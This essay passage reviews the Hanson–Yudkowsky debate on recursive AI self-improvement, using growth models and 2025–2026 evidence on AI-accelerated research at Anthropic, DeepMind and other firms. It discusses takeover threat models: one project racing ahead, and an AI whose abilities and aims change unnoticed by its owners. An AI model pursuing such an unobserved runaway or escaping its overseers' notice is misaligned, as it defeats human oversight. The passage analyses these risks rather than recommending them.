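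Hanson then objected to the definition, arguing that if "adding a recursion" means replacing one equation with another, a system has either made the change or not, so Engelbart could not have been "not recursive enough". Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart had lacked a strong, sustained recursion. His improvements did not speed up his engineering enough to produce many more improvements, much as a bond with a low interest rate grows slowly. He said the real question was whether better tools would change the rate of progress tremendously or only by a small fraction. Hanson asked where the line between the two was.

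Hanson is right that the equation does not measure the strength of the feedback. Yudkowsky was also wrong to tell Hanson that the new version would be slower than the original wherever returns were less than proportional. If F is the square root, the original, y = √t, reaches 10 when t is 100. The new version, dy/dt = √y, reaches 2,601 in the same time if it starts from 1. It keeps growing without exploding, which also fits poorly with his view that a self-improving AI would almost certainly either stop improving or explode.

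But Yudkowsky's windfall test had already supplied the missing number, k, which has a natural dividing line at 1. The objection shows that the equation fails as a definition, but it does not refute the claim about Engelbart. Its weakness is instead that Yudkowsky never measured k for Engelbart's laboratory, and the 20%, 2%, 50% and 1% figures are all assumptions.

Hanson's last complaint was that the model was "extremely stark" and left out things that even the simplest standard models of growth include. On 24 November, Yudkowsky had written that economists did not ask where discoveries come from, but he withdrew the remark when Hanson and another reader pointed him to economic research on the question. In *New report*, his 2013 announcement of a long paper on the subject, he called the central issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much minds improve when mental work is invested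 in improving them. A project's returns of this kind can be too low. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) connects the idea with what economists call returns to research.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a model that includes some of the missing features. The economist Charles Jones introduced its main equation in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

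Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is above 0 and is higher when new ideas quickly get harder to find. Because the exponent on A is below 1, technology grows more slowly than exponentially if the number of researchers stays fixed.

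If AIs do the research on a fixed set of computers, and A measures how efficiently they use those computers, the amount of research labour rises in proportion to A. The exponent on A then becomes 1 + λ − β. For example, if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the exponent with human researchers is 0.5 and growth is steady. With AI researchers it is 1.3, and A grows towards infinity at a definite date, as with the engineers on Intel's chips. If β were 1, the exponent would be 0 with human researchers and 0.8 with AI researchers, and neither would produce an explosion.

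This restates Yudkowsky's exception in Hanson's terms. A tool that does the researchers' thinking changes the equation, as Yudkowsky claimed, whereas a mouse does not. But whether that change leads to an explosion depends on λ and β, which Yudkowsky's model left out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that returns in software may be high enough for an explosion, though the evidence is not conclusive.

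Ord adds a condition that recalls Hanson's short aiding cycles. Growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the length of each round of improvement shrinks towards zero, however large the improvements are. If each round includes a month-long physical experiment, faster thinking can shorten only the rest of the round.

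## Where the two positions part, and what AI companies have shown since

In 2008 nobody could test Yudkowsky's exception, because no program did enough of a programmer's thinking to matter. By 2026 AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The experience of Anthropic and its rivals bears on two questions that Hanson and Yudkowsky disputed, whether a tool that thinks will speed up its own development and whether one firm can keep the gains. Investors have also been answering Hanson's original question through their investments.

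### Does a tool that thinks speed up the next one?

Yudkowsky made some predictions in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", a December 2008 post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. He allowed that programmers with only partial insight might build a mind that does many tasks well but can't improve itself, and might improve it smoothly up to average human ability. He thought this less likely than a foom and said this outcome would count against his view to some degree. On his analysis, the programmers should not be able to keep improving such a mind smoothly past the smartest humans without setting off a foom.

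The smooth path describes the past few years rather well. Researchers trained each generation of models, and their abilities rose fairly steadily. The question now is whether the models have begun to do some of the work of improving AI.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, calls recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Faisal (2026) adds in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu stopped short of saying the process runs on its own.

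Four models in five weeks is a faster release schedule, but each model may be a smaller advance. The remark is also an executive's judgement of his own products.

A measurement at Anthropic gives firmer evidence in the same direction. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access to its internal data for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On the main measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. On those figures, AI alone would have raised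 the rate to about 1.7 times the earlier one.

The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the finding but concedes that public models alone could fit a single jump with an otherwise unchanged pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic had kept internal. Outsiders can't check much of that case, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

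Even so, a rise of 70% is much larger than the gain from a mouse, or the 6% that Yudkowsky guessed Intel's engineers would gain from far better computers. If METR is roughly right, a tool that does some of the thinking has had a much larger effect than other tools, as he said it would.

But a faster rate doesn't necessarily compound. Like Yudkowsky's compiler, Anthropic could speed up for a while and then level off, and one year of data can't show whether it will level off. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

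### Which parts of the work have moved

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce four times as much as they would without AI, which Anthropic also thinks is too high.

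Yudkowsky had warned about this kind of measure when he wrote that people notice the typing and miss the thinking. If writing code takes up 30% of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster, the researcher gets only 1.36 times as much done. Coding would have to take up 57% of the researcher's time for the same speedup to double their output. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applies several economic models to Anthropic's figure and concludes that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, provided the new code is as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

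Claude does best when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold one. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

A more open-ended test was about whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and recovered 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

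Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The rise is informative, but the 64% is weak evidence of who has better judgement overall, because Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly. Anthropic still thinks people are better at choosing which problems matter. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers with a plain no, based on early results from a new test of AI's ability to innovate.

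So the developers still supply some of the thinking, and Yudkowsky's calculation about the small firm suggests that even a modest human share could hold the whole process back. Anthropic answers that breakthroughs in AI are years apart and most progress comes from scaling up, seeing what breaks, and fixing it. This argument is awkward for Hanson because a firm that can run thousands of copies of a capable model may be able to produce for itself many of the small insights he thought Engelbart's team lacked. The copies still can't tell the firm what customers find wrong with a product.

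Whether the gains compound depends on how fast new improvements get harder to find. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated this for the research group Forethought in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). Their parameter r is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research put into it doubles. In the equation that Ord uses, r is λ ÷ β. Once AI does all the research, r works much like k, with the dividing line again at 1. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the one before, and if r is below 1, each comes later. (Unlike a reactor with k below 1, software with r below 1 keeps improving, only more and more slowly.)

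Davidson and Houlden put r at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and researchers never duplicate each other's work, so that λ is 1. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last. The second takes 5.3 months, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into about four and a half years. With r at 0.4, the second doubling takes 17 months and the third takes four years. The estimate slightly favours Yudkowsky, but its range is too wide to rule out either man's expectation.

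### Do the improvements stay inside one firm?

A compounding process would still not give one project a commanding lead if its rivals could copy each improvement. Hanson's "Friendliness Factors" lists what determines a leader's advantage. One factor is shared standards, which help rivals use leaked information. For example, a stolen drawing of a better lathe is more useful to a machine shop that already uses the same screw threads. Other factors increase the leader's advantage, such as starting with more resources or competing in a market where one win makes the next easier.

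Yudkowsky added that competitors with very different designs will get very different results, and in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" he explained why this should keep an AI's gains from spreading to other AIs. Suppose two AIs see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concept of it. What they later learn about apples is then in effect written in two different languages, even if the AIs run the same program. With different programs, translation is harder still. AI developers in 2008 shared raw data, such as records of chess games, but hardly ever what a program had learned from the data. An AI would therefore find it much easier to change its own code than to sell the change to another AI. Yudkowsky granted that very sophisticated AIs might trade abstract insights, but AIs that sophisticated could do AI research themselves, and he doubted that many would get so far before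 one took off.

The industry has turned out much closer to Hanson's picture. According to Anthropic, all current frontier models use the Transformer, a network design Google researchers published in 2017. Developers also got around the translation problem by having one model write worked answers and training another model on them. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model to improve models from Alibaba and Meta.

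R1 also showed how briefly a secret can last. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the training method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability that anyone could download, and published the method used to train it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that downloadable models trailed the best models by about three months on average. Staff also take knowledge with them when they leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in the summer of 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a new laboratory.

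Yudkowsky was more accurate in another part of the same post. He argued against the prediction, which he attributed to Hanson, that there would be many specialised AIs that match people only as a group. He doubted that anyone could replace a human researcher in one field without building something able to learn many jobs. Today's leading models are general in this way. For example, the same Claude model can write software, run experiments and discuss history.

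AI companies also keep some of their information and models private. METR quotes Anthropic as saying that the redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". UberTool would keep its tools private for the same reason. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones and run their own AIs with vastly more computing power than outsiders can.

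How much a head start matters depends on the leader's speed. If rivals are three months behind and the leader doubles its pace, that gap amounts to six months of progress at the old rate. If the leader made a year's progress every week, as in the faster versions of a foom, rivals would be 13 years of progress behind before the first leak reached them. So the record of leaks is good evidence for Hanson's position at the present pace, but much weaker evidence about what would happen during a foom.

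Anthropic's acceleration looks larger than that of developers as a whole, which might be the start of such a lead. If Anthropic has doubled its pace and a rival has not, the gap between them grows each year by a year's progress at the old pace. But METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

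### What investors have paid for

Most of the money has gone to companies that sell their AI as they improve it. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at almost $1 trillion in June, as it prepared to go public. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in 2026. Forecasts of sharply accelerating growth have come true in these cases. Much of the revenue buys computing power for the next models, so paying customers fund the improvement, as the professional investor who turned UberTool down would have wanted. Selling the products also lets competitors use them. A company that sells one model while using a better one itself is only partly an UberTool.

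Safe Superintelligence comes much closer. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024 and told Bloomberg that the company would do nothing else until it had built its first product, a safe superintelligence. By September it had raised $1 billion with about ten employees, according to Reuters. In April 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, still without a product. Its investors accepted terms much like the ones Hanson's readers had laughed at, although the company promised safe AI and did not promise to take over the world's industries.

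Even this company has found isolation difficult. Its chief executive, Daniel Gross, left in mid-2025 and joined Meta. That November, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company might release something earlier than planned, partly because people need to see powerful AI in use. One of Hanson's readers had similarly argued in 2008 that progress doesn't happen in a vacuum.

Ricursive Intelligence's plan is more like an aiding cycle. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who had worked on AI for chip design at Google, founded it in 2025 so that AI could design better chips, which would then run better AI. It raised $300 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4 billion. But it intends to sell its design tools to chip makers, and in this respect it is like Anthropic and unlike UberTool.

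None of these sums shows that a closed team can outpace the world. An investor who thinks success at Safe Superintelligence would be worth $10 trillion would break even at a $32 billion valuation if the chance of success were 0.32%, ignoring interest and later dilution. As with Hanson's hockey-stick plan, the investment looks worthwhile mainly because the prize is so large. Investors may also hope to sell their shares to someone more optimistic, or to a larger company that wants the staff. Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence before hiring Gross. The valuations do show that some professional investors now take the prize seriously. But investors need results to judge whether the plan works, and a company that sells nothing gives them very few.

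### Hanson's and Yudkowsky's later views

By 2017 Yudkowsky's argument relied less on self-improvement. That October he wrote about AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and played better without centuries of human knowledge of the game. Programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, and Yudkowsky admitted he would have lost money betting against such speed. He concluded that something could look like a foom without any self-improvement, and that one laboratory could get far ahead of all the others.

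Go may be a misleading example, since a program can play millions of games against itself and the rules always determine who won. The language models that came next learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's view that ability comes largely from accumulated culture. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone, whichever group builds it. That warning doesn't depend on one project getting far ahead of the others.

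Hanson was still sceptical in March 2023. In "AI Risk, Again", on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that a foom needs one AI to find a far better way of improving itself than anyone else has, while its owners fail to notice how much its abilities and aims are changing. He thought this combination very unlikely.

AI companies have since started looking for such changes, with mixed success. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research.
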